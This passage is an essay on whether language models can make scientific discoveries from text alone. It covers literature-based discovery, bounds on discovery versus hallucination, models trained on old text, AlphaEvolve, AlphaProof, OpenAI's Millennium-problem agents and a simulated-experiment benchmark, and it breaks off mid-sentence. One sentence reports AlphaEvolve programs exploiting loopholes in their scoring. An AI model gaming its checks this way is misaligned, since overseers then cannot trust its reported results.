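In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes small arteries in the fingers and toes clamp shut, and the skin turns white and numb. Swanson read that many of these patients had thick blood, over-reactive arteries, and platelets (the cell fragments that form clots) that clumped too easily. Other researchers had reported that fish oil reduced all three problems. Swanson suggested in 1986 that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. The two groups of researchers almost never cited each other, which may be why nobody had published the idea. He called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge".

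His method amounted to five steps:

1. Start with a disease and collect the papers on it.
2. List the bodily changes that those papers link to the disease, such as thick blood.
3. Search other papers for substances that push those changes in the opposite direction.
4. Check whether anyone has already written about the substance and the disease together.
5. If not, propose the substance as a treatment.

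In 1988 Don Swanson listed eleven indirect links between magnesium and migraine. For example, magnesium limits the flow of calcium into the cells of artery walls, as do some drugs that doctors were already using to prevent migraine. He and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program called Arrowsmith to help find such links.

Doctors have since tested both ideas. In a 1989 trial, 32 patients with Raynaud's took either fish oil or olive oil, and researchers tried to trigger attacks with cold water. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, cold water did not trigger an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil and 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Fish oil did not help patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease. Two trials of magnesium for migraine appeared in 1996. In one, with 81 patients, attacks fell by 42 per cent with magnesium and 16 per cent with a placebo. In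 the other, with 69 patients, magnesium did no better than the placebo.

Swanson could not have predicted these details from his reading, because the papers on fish oil gave no sign that it would help one kind of Raynaud's and not the other. A chain of published links also doesn't show how large the final effect will be, or whether the substance does something else that cancels it out. And if papers link a disease to 50 bodily changes, and each change to 100 substances, a program that follows every link will produce up to 5,000 candidates. Swanson used his own judgement to pick two promising ones. As with Neptune and the positron, his best-known successes don't show how often the method works.

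Vahe Tshitoyan, Anubhav Jain and colleagues in California came closer to measuring a success rate in 2019. They trained a program on 3.3 million abstracts, mostly about materials. It gave each word a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts had similar lists. The researchers then ranked materials by how close their lists were to that of "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. To test the method, they repeated the ranking using only abstracts published before a given year. The program's top 50 unstudied candidates were about eight times as likely as randomly chosen materials to appear in thermoelectric research within the next five years. These were real predictions from text alone, but they were partly predictions of what researchers would choose to study, and researchers read the same papers.

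### Facts seen once

A language model can produce far more new claims than Swanson did, and many of them are false. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, try to estimate how many true claims to expect.

They start from an estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking codes in the Second World War. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she saw only once. If she had seen the other 99 first, any given bird would have been a new species to her only if it was the only one of its species on her list, which is true of 20 birds in 100. So the chance that her next bird will be a new species is about 20 per cent.

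The same reasoning applies to statements. If 20 per cent of the statements in a model's training text appear only once, about 20 per cent of the statements in further text of the same kind should be new to it. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things really occur, must therefore make statements it has never seen about 20 per cent of the time. In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this to prove that a calibrated model will make false statements, assuming that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under those assumptions, a model would have almost no chance of making a discovery.

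Uzunoglu and colleagues replace the last assumption. They divide unseen statements into a small frontier of plausible ones and a vast remainder of arbitrary ones. Given the training text, each frontier statement has a probability of being true that lies between two numbers, α and β. If γ is the average of these probabilities over the frontier statements that a model actually makes, then

expected discoveries / expected false frontier claims = γ / (1 − γ).

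Since γ lies between α and β, this ratio lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). The paper calls it the exchange rate between discovery and hallucination. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, the ratio runs from 1/9 to 1, so each discovery comes with between one and nine false claims.

They also put a ceiling on the share of a model's output that can be discoveries:

share ≤ β × (*m* + *c* + √(3 ln(3/δ)/*N*)),

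where *m* is the proportion of training statements that appear once, *c* is the model's calibration error, *N* is the number of training documents, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With *m* at 0.2, perfect calibration and a very large *N*, the ceiling is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. With only 10,000 documents and δ at 0.05, it rises to about 0.12.

For example, the model might make 100 statements, 20 of them new. At best, all 20 come from the frontier and half are true, which gives ten discoveries and ten false claims. If instead ten are arbitrary and only one of the ten from the frontier is true, the model makes one discovery and 19 false claims.

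No training method can beat the exchange rate, because the probabilities depend only on the evidence in the text, and only further evidence can change them. This is a precise argument that a learner needs feedback from the world, but it has a large exception. A statement that follows logically from the training text has a probability of 1, however hard it is to derive. Uzunoglu and colleagues class such statements as obvious and leave them out of the frontier, so their limits don't apply to a theorem that nobody has yet proved from known axioms.

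They also assume, unrealistically, that each document contains one statement and that no false statement appears in the training text, although journals contain many false positives. They admit that α and β are hard to estimate in practice, so nobody can yet calculate the exchange rate for medicine or physics.

### Testing the theory on materials and genes

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether facts seen once lead to more discoveries by further training two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials task, a model had to name an exact compound from a list of chemical elements, some target properties and the positions of the atoms without their identities. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test compounds first appeared in a September 2025 copy. Both models' original training data ended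 before November 2024.

The researchers built training sets of equal size in which between 0 and 100 per cent of the examples had a combination of elements that appeared only once. With 16 attempts per compound, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3 per cent of the test compounds when no examples had a unique combination, 22.5 per cent when half did, and 27.8 per cent when all did. The first gain is small enough to be chance, so most of the evidence comes from the second.

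In the second task, on gene regulation, the models received a 200-base stretch of DNA and had to find the single edit that would change its activity by stated amounts in three types of human cell. This is hard because there are 600 ways to substitute just one base. The researchers counted a sequence as unique if no other training example shared more than 150 bases with it. Both models again found more correct answers as the proportion of unique examples rose, whether they had one attempt or 16.

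Other results helped rule out simple explanations. More reasoning before each answer raised the success rate in the materials task but did not remove the trend. Training three or five times on the same examples did remove it, as the theory predicts, because the models' calibration got worse. The trend held when the researchers kept the number of different element combinations fixed at 5,000 in 10,000 examples. But this test also changed how many examples the repeated combinations had. When no combination was unique, each had two examples, and when 4,000 were unique, the other 1,000 had six each. The model may have benefited from seeing several compounds of the same elements.

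The main result also differs from the theory's prediction. On the newer compounds, 98 to 99 per cent of the model's answers were formulas it hadn't seen in training, whatever the share of unique examples. So the model made more discoveries because a larger share of its new formulas were right, not because it produced more of them. The researchers attribute this to differences between the older and newer compounds, which their theorems don't cover. When they tested the model on compounds held back from the older copy, both discoveries and false answers increased, as the theory predicts.

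These were rediscoveries, because every correct answer was already in a database. The model was also given atom positions taken from the compound it was supposed to find, which a chemist looking for a new compound would not have. Without those positions, it found 20.6 per cent of the compounds at best. That is still a good score for a model that had never seen the answers and got no feedback on its guesses. But the training examples were database entries and laboratory results written out as text, so these experiments fall between learning from prose and learning from measurements.

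### Models that have read only old books

Demis Hassabis has proposed a more demanding test, which is whether a model trained only on text written up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Physicists could check the model's attempt against the known theory without running an experiment. If its training text really stopped in 1911, the model could not have read the theory.

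Several groups have trained models on old text, although mostly for other purposes. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, which was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens, almost all from books in Harvard's library. Smaller models, such as GPT-1900 and *GPT-1905*, were trained on text that stops just before special relativity.

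Luo and colleagues compared several of these with modern models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren:

| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8% | 28.2% |
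| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. TypewriterLM's score on the harder questions is barely better than chance, though Luo and colleagues take it as a sign of real reasoning ability. Some questions may need knowledge from after 1913, which would make the old models look worse than they are.

No model has passed Hassabis's test, and nobody has shown a model trained only on old text arriving at relativity or quantum theory. At least one developer has the test in mind. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* lists reinforcement learning on discovery as the last stage of the plan for GPT-1900. Levine and colleagues suggest asking their model, Talkie, for later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. Talkie's text stops a few months before Dirac predicted the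 positron, so the positron would also make a good question, provided that the text includes the physics papers of 1930. So far they have tested whether Talkie can learn to write computer programs from a few examples. It solved a few of the simplest problems, in one case by changing a plus sign to a minus sign in a program it had been shown.

These models are weak partly because there is little old text, and it often contains errors from the software that read the scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on the same works transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model as capable as the original ChatGPT. But scientists credited models of that standard with almost no discoveries.

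The training text also lacks much of what Einstein read. Both groups used mainly English text, while Einstein and many of the physicists he relied on published in German. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text, though some of the Harvard books are also about science.

### Text that leaks from the future

A single page from a later physics textbook could invalidate Hassabis's test, and later text is hard to keep out because libraries add notes to old books and editors write new introductions. An earlier version of Talkie could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed after becoming president in 1933, and the current version can give some details of the Second World War.

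Luo and colleagues checked for such leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They first measured how improbable each model found a description of each event. For the old models, descriptions became more improbable around the date when their training text ended, while a modern model showed no such rise. They then asked the models about the events and had another model mark the answers. The best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and a correct explanation for only 6.2 per cent of events before its cutoff and 0.1 per cent of those after it. The second figure, one event in 1,168, is weak evidence that leaks were rare, because a model that recalls few of the events in its training text would also recall few leaked ones. If it recalled leaked events as often as ordinary ones, one visible leak would mean about 16 in its training text. Talkie gives better evidence, since by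 the same standard it recalled 34.5 per cent of earlier events and no later ones. By a looser standard, which did not require the year, it recalled 0.9 per cent of later events.

The researchers traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to an error in library records. The records may date a journal by the year it began, so a volume printed decades later can be mistaken for an old one. Scientific journals can be misdated this way because they often run for decades.

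Developers can also introduce modern ideas when they teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge Talkie's answers and admit that this influenced the model. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues built their example answers from old documents, using only words from the source passage and a short list of common ones such as "the", though Claude wrote some of the questions.

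### Why a modern model can't simply forget

It would be much easier to tell a capable modern model to ignore everything after 1911. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested three models with such instructions. Some questions had answers that depended on a later event the question didn't mention. GPT-4o answered as if it didn't know about the event on only 50.5 per cent of these questions. When it was also told to think step by step, its success rate fell to 25.1 per cent, probably because its reasoning brought up the facts it was supposed to ignore. This is a serious problem for Hassabis's test, which requires reasoning.

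Asai and colleagues got better results by having the models restate the cutoff date and list relevant facts known by then. The best rate on these questions was still only 71.2 per cent, from gpt-oss-120b. None of the three models is recent, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

Instructions don't reliably make a model write like an earlier period. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program trained to date prose placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century, even when GPT-4o had 20 examples to imitate. Extra training on about 200 period passages worked better, but experts asked to pick the genuine passage from a set of four chose it 56 per cent of the time and the retrained model's version 30 per cent of the time.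 Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model may have to train on period text from the start.

Physicists in 1911 faced many unsolved puzzles, and a modern model's weights reflect the knowledge that gravity, light and the geometry of space belong together. Even if the model perfectly obeyed an instruction to mention nothing later than 1911, that knowledge could lead it to the right combination, and nobody could tell this from insight.

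The person who writes the question can also give the answer away. The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha argues that scientists of the time could not have prompted a language model to make a discovery like special relativity, because they did not yet have the ideas needed to ask for it. A modern tester has those ideas and can put them into the question. For example, asking a model trained on text up to 1911 what happens to a beam of light in an accelerating box already does much of Einstein's work for it.

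### What would settle the matter

A fair version of Hassabis's test would need a stronger model and the period's physics journals in German, French and English. Historians could write the questions from puzzles physicists had published by 1911, such as Mercury's orbit, without hinting that one theory would solve several of them. The testers would publish every theory the model proposed and ask it to calculate Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds with no adjustable numbers. They could also train a second copy with a few later physics pages added, to learn what a leaked answer looks like. If the clean model reached Einstein's equations in a few attempts, reasoning over text would have been enough for one of the hardest cases in science. A failure would mean little unless the model could already solve hard physics problems of its time.

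Researchers could run a medical version much sooner. According to Luo and colleagues, others have already trained families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. The largest has only four billion parameters, so the test might need a stronger one. A model trained only on text published through 2010 could propose 1,000 treatments by Swanson's method, and researchers could compare them with the results of later trials, including the unpublished failures in the FDA's files. Companies run trials only on ideas that already seem promising, so laboratories would also have to test a random sample of the proposals that never reached a trial.

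The researchers could then show the model half of these results and ask it for another 1,000 treatments. If a third of the first batch worked and the second batch did no better, the text would have contained most of what the model needed. If almost none of the first batch worked and the second batch did much better, the model would have needed the results.

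## Mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer

A clinical trial takes years to produce one result, while a computer can run a short program or check one step of a proof in less than a second. Mathematics and programming seldom require physical experiments, but a model working in them can get exact feedback on almost everything it tries. These fields can therefore show whether a model needs feedback even when it doesn't need new facts about the world.

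Checking a finished proof only helps people decide whether to believe it. A check helps the model only if the model gets the result while it is still working, or if developers use the result in training.

### Programs that a computer can score

In December 2023 Google DeepMind published FunSearch, one of the first systems to use a language model to find a new mathematical result, which concerned cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in *n* dimensions, with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, that has no three points on a line. The coordinates are added modulo 3, so 2 + 1 is 0. The card game Set is the four-dimensional case, where a player can lay out at most 20 of the 81 cards without making a winning triple. Nobody knows the maximum size of a cap set beyond six dimensions.

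FunSearch's language model does not list points. It writes a short function that gives each point a priority, and a fixed program then goes through the points from the highest priority to the lowest, adding each one that doesn't complete a line. The system repeats this loop:

1. It picks two programs from an archive, favouring high scorers, and shows them to the model, the worse one first.
2. The model writes a third program that continues the series.
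3. An evaluator runs the new program and discards it if it crashes or takes too long. Otherwise, the program's score is the size of its cap set.
4. The system adds the program to the archive, from which it will draw the next pair.

The archive is divided into separate groups of programs. Every few hours the system empties the worse half of the groups and restarts each with a good program from one of the better groups, so the whole search can't get stuck in the same dead end.

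FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous best was 496. It did so in only 4 of 140 runs, and the method tries about a million programs. The language model, whose weights never changed, wrote the programs, and the evaluator picked out the few good ones.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the same loop with stronger models. It can rewrite whole programs and needs thousands of attempts instead of millions. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve was also tried on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer about three-quarters of the time and beat it about a fifth of the time.

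Its developers also tested how much the loop contributed by giving the model the same starting program every time, so that it never saw its earlier successes. It did much worse on the two tasks they tried. In 2026, Yonatan Gideoni and colleagues disputed the general importance of such loops in *Simple Baselines Are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They found that much simpler methods, such as sampling many programs and keeping the best, could match the loops. For mathematical problems, what people put in the prompt and how they set up the search mattered more. Sampling many programs and keeping the best still requires a check, but only to choose among finished answers.

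### What mathematicians found when they looked again

Within weeks of AlphaEvolve's announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic had found a version of the 48-multiplication method that doesn't use complex numbers. Other mathematicians beat some of AlphaEvolve's records. One record was the best known lower bound on a number that compares how many different sums and differences a set of whole numbers can produce. AlphaEvolve had raised the bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584, and Robert Gerbicz soon raised it to 1.17305 with a set far too large to write out.

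Timo Berthold and colleagues asked whether some of these problems needed a language model. They wrote several of the geometric ones as ordinary optimisation problems and gave them to two standard solvers, which matched AlphaEvolve's answers and in several cases improved on them. Some of the old records had probably stood because few people had tried hard to beat them, so beating them is weaker evidence of insight.

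In November 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner, two of whom work at DeepMind, reported the most thorough re-examination, which covered 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer to most of them and improved on a few, though the researchers had to guard against programs that exploited loopholes in the scoring. Sometimes it found a pattern that worked for every size of a problem, not just one. For one problem about geometry with finitely many points, another Google model then proved that the pattern always works, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean.

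### AlphaProof and the proof checker

AlphaProof is closer to AlphaGo, because the checker's results change its weights. Suppose it has to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². It might apply induction in Lean, which would replace the goal with two others, proving the claim for zero and proving that if it holds for some number, it holds for the next. Lean returns either the remaining goals or an error after every command, so AlphaProof can search ahead as AlphaGo did. A branch succeeds only when AlphaProof has proved every goal on it, and each step subtracts a point from its score, which favours short proofs.

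DeepMind needed far more exercises than people had written in Lean, so it used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but the program could still try to prove or disprove them.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A companion program for geometry solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into Lean. AlphaProof took up to three days, during which it generated variations on each problem and trained on them.

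A year later, Google and OpenAI each reported a model that solved five of the six problems at the next Olympiad. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit and without a proof checker. This shows that a trained model can get through hours of difficult mathematics without outside correction. It doesn't show that a model can do without feedback in training, because the developers had used reinforcement learning beforehand. The Olympiad problems also already had solutions, and the people who set them had made sure that bright teenagers could solve them in a few hours.

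### Open problems in 2026

In 2000 the mathematician Alain Connes said that the seven Millennium Prize problems "are totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. For most of the next 25 years, few people would have disagreed.

Language models solved smaller problems first. The Week's *The controversy over OpenAI's maths miracle* relays a New Scientist report that Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood for nearly a century. Levent Alpöge was using the model, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. The conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials and their Jacobian determinant, which measures how much a function stretches space near each point. It said that whenever this determinant is a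 constant other than zero, the function has an inverse that is also built from polynomials. For example, the function that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*).

A counterexample may be very hard to find, but anyone can use computer algebra to check that it has a constant determinant and sends two different points to the same place. Disproofs like this suit a generate-and-check loop well. Proving that something never happens is harder, because no single calculation can confirm it.

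OpenAI then tried an internal version of its Astra model on ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. It reported solving each for under $2,000 and published Lean versions of the proofs. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. When OpenAI released hundreds more solutions in October, it did report how many problems its model had failed to solve.

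According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI added three larger results on 26 October. One extends the Kakeya conjecture to every dimension. The conjecture concerns how small a region can be if a needle can point in every direction inside it. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output for these two but withheld the third result, the Yang–Mills proof.

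Five physicists reviewed that proof and said on 10 November that they were satisfied with it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They published about a million lines of Lean and checked that the code states the right problem, but they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. The proof covers only the first half of the prize problem, that the theory is mathematically sound, and it extends work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished this half by the 1990s. He guesses that the second half, which has no comparable earlier work to build on, is "pretty far off". If he is right, the model followed a route that was already in the written record and that people had lacked the patience to finish.

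### How OpenAI's agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∆*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, ν the viscosity and *f* any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. The prize question is whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, an event called a blowup.

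The official statement allows an outside force *f* in a disproof, so a mathematician can choose a flow first and then define *f* as whatever makes the two sides of the equation balance. The difficulty is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while *f* stays smooth, which requires the terms that grow without limit to cancel almost perfectly. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing this approach. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and becomes longer and thinner as it speeds up.

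According to OpenAI, the work began on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They gave groups of agents different versions of the question, some calling for a proof and others for a disproof. They also set easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents settled the Euler question, for a fluid with no outside force acting on it, in about 50 hours.

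The researchers then moved agents over from the other prize problems and showed them the Euler solution. Later they used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the rest. They switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through. A group with about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra needed 17 more hours to write and check a Lean version.

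The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives said the cost was in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, so the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

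The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, but OpenAI hasn't said how often they did either, or how many arguments they dropped because a calculation failed, so it's unclear how much they depended on checks. Lean came in after the agents had their proof, so it seems to have confirmed the result rather than guided the search. But after the Cambridge-led team found that the Lean code and the written paper don't match, OpenAI said its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, Astra may have found part of the second one with corrections from Lean along the way.

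| System | Did checks train the model? | Did checks guide the work? |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | Not within the loop, where the weights stay fixed | Yes, a score for every program |
| AlphaProof | Yes, Lean's verdicts | Yes, Lean's reply to every step |
| Olympiad models of 2025 | Reinforcement learning, with few details published | No |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents | OpenAI has not said | They could run code, and Lean came afterwards |

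People also supplied some of the guidance. OpenAI's staff chose which versions to try, noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes the most promising target, and decided when to share ideas between groups. They moved the agents in response to feedback, since one problem had been solved and the others had not.

### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge had worked on the forced approach for almost a year. They used Claude and Codex, and kept their drafts in Codex. Progress was slow until 15 August, when, according to Scientific American, they proved a blowup for the Euler equations. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) lists two other fluid equations for which they also published proofs with Lean code.

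Buckmaster released the work hours before OpenAI's announcement. Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem* reports his complaints that OpenAI turned to the problem only after hearing of his progress, and that it twice asked him to drop Alpöge as co-author because Alpöge works for a competitor. He also said he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

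OpenAI acknowledges that the pair's result on the forced Euler problem came first, and says its staff and agents saw none of their work before it was public. At first it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way", as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports.

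The dispute affects what the proof is evidence for, because if drafts had reached the model through training, its success would partly be recall, as with AlphaFold 3 and familiar molecules. But even on OpenAI's account, the agents did not start from nothing. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone and notes that it follows a strategy close to one that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested, which the agents could read. The rumour also helped, because OpenAI learned from it that such problems might now be within reach.

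### Where the proof stands

On 11 September the Clay Mathematics Institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI says it won't claim the prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result by far the most important proof an AI model has found, if it holds up. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying the BBC, reported that by early December people had not verified it as confidently as the Riemann proof, and that the institute had not decided on the prize for either. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute had written the rules "in a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

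Most specialists care more about the case where no external force acts on the fluid. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a blowup for that case in a 79-page paper. One step depends on a file of numerical data that they did not release with the paper, so other mathematicians could not fully check the result.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Most of the models behind these results were trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. If it only improves reliability, the abilities came from text.

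In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this training. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. Yue and colleagues gave one pair of models up to 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems from a 2024 American school competition. Both models solved 19, only the original model solved 4, and neither solved 7.

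An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that, of two problems, the untrained model solves the first 10 per cent of the time and the second 1 per cent of the time. The trained model solves the first 80 per cent of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model's average success rate is 40 per cent, against 5.5 per cent for the untrained model. With 500 attempts at each, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still solve only the first, because training removed its small chance of solving the second.

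Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that the count includes lucky guesses. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained models did better. But lucky guesses don't explain the whole finding. Yue and colleagues read the working behind some rare successes on an easier set of problems and found that nearly all included a sound solution. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing doesn't help.

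Other researchers found that models gained new skills after longer or differently designed training. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it learned to solve some that the original model had failed on every attempt. Lifan Yuan and colleagues invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that no model could have read about them. They first taught a model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two. This taught the model a new skill, combining functions it already knew, and it went on to solve some problems that combined three or more. A model trained by imitating correct solutions mostly failed at these.

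For long proofs, the distinction between sharpening an old skill and adding a new one may not matter much. If a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate to 90 per cent a step, it will succeed about once in eight. The model could already do each step, but after training it can prove theorems that it would practically never have proved before. AlphaGo Zero is the extreme case of skill gained through training, since all its skill came from self-play and search.

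### When the check costs computing power

Research on machine learning lies between mathematics and the laboratory sciences. Its experiments are programs, so an agent can write and run them without a laboratory, but a test often means training a model, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. AlphaEvolve did best on the parts that take little computing to test. It sped up one core calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut the total training time by about 1 per cent. Ideas about how to train a large model are harder to test, because an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one. This might be one reason METR saw no clear change in how fast people cut the training time of a small language model, although that test takes fairly little computing.

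### What would settle the point

A company with a strong model could give it 200 unsolved problems under three conditions, with the same number of tokens each time. The agents would have no tools in the first condition, could run code in the second, and could use both code and Lean in the third. Lean would check the proofs in every condition, and the company would publish each attempt, including the failures. The stored copy of the internet would have to end before anyone had circulated work on the problems. If the agents without tools solved nearly as many problems as those with tools, reasoning would be enough in mathematics once a model is trained.

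To test the effect of feedback during training, developers could make three copies of one text-trained model. They would leave the first unchanged, train the second on mathematicians' grades and train the third on the results of Lean's proof checks. Each copy would then make a million attempts at the same theorems. If the first copy eventually proved everything the third did, the feedback would have saved time but added nothing beyond the text. If only the third copy proved some of the theorems, a model would need exact feedback to go beyond the text it learned from, even in a field that requires no new facts.

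## What agents do when they can run simulated experiments

A proof checker judges steps that a model derives from known axioms, but someone studying an unfamiliar system has to choose measurements that might reveal its unknown rules. Researchers can give a language model this task cheaply by hiding an invented law in a computer simulation and letting the model run experiments, which return results almost at once. If text-trained models were held back only by a lack of feedback, agents with such a simulator should usually find the law.

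One earlier benchmark, NewtonBench, tests whether agents can discover altered versions of famous physical laws. Lorup (2026) reports in *Openhagen Worlds* that reasoning models found the formula in 70 to 100 per cent of the easiest cases, but only two of them exceeded 6 per cent in the hardest. These agents already knew which quantities the law involved, an advantage scientists often lack.

### Eighty invented worlds

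Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *UNSATZ*, took that help away. Physicists call a trial form for an equation an ansatz, and in this benchmark the agent has to supply its own. A program invents the equations of each "world" from a private random seed, so no model can have read them. The 80 worlds cover 20 kinds of system, such as reaction vessels, coupled networks and spreading chemicals. An investigation has five steps:

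1. The agent reads a description of the signals it can record, the settings it can change, the price of each type of experiment and its budget. The description omits the equations and the number of hidden quantities, and warns that some signals may be meaningless.
2. The agent buys experiments. Its budget is two and a half to four times what someone who already knew the form of the equations would need.
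3. It writes a guess at the equations as a short program and leaves the coefficients blank.
4. A separate program, the fitter, finds the coefficients that best match the data and returns them with the remaining error. The agent can revise its equations and refit them for free.
5. The agent submits a final program, and the benchmark compares its predictions with experiments the agent never saw.

These hidden tests start the system outside its ordinary range, disturb it in ways that were unavailable to the agent, or run it up to ten times longer than usual. For most worlds, the score is the typical size of the prediction error divided by how much the signal varies. Ji and colleagues count a world as solved if this ratio is below 0.1 in the worst of the three groups of tests. Worlds with built-in randomness have a similar standard for predicted probabilities.

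### Two populations and their food

In one ecology world, the agent can record two populations over time and set the rate at which nutrients flow in. It has a budget of 243 units. A standard run uses 2 units, a sudden addition to one population uses 6, holding a population at a fixed level uses 8, and reading one hidden quantity at one moment uses 15.

The true equations contain two hidden stores of food. Each population eats the food that the other needs to grow, so they harm each other without interacting directly. Suddenly adding to one population can help reveal this. If the other population is affected immediately, the two probably interact directly, whereas a delayed effect suggests that something between them is running out.

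OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra bought 18 runs and seven readings of hidden quantities, which cost 242 of its 243 units. A request for a hidden quantity that doesn't exist comes back empty, so an agent can also pay to learn how many there are. Once Astra had established that there were two, it fitted equations with one store and with two side by side, and finally submitted these:

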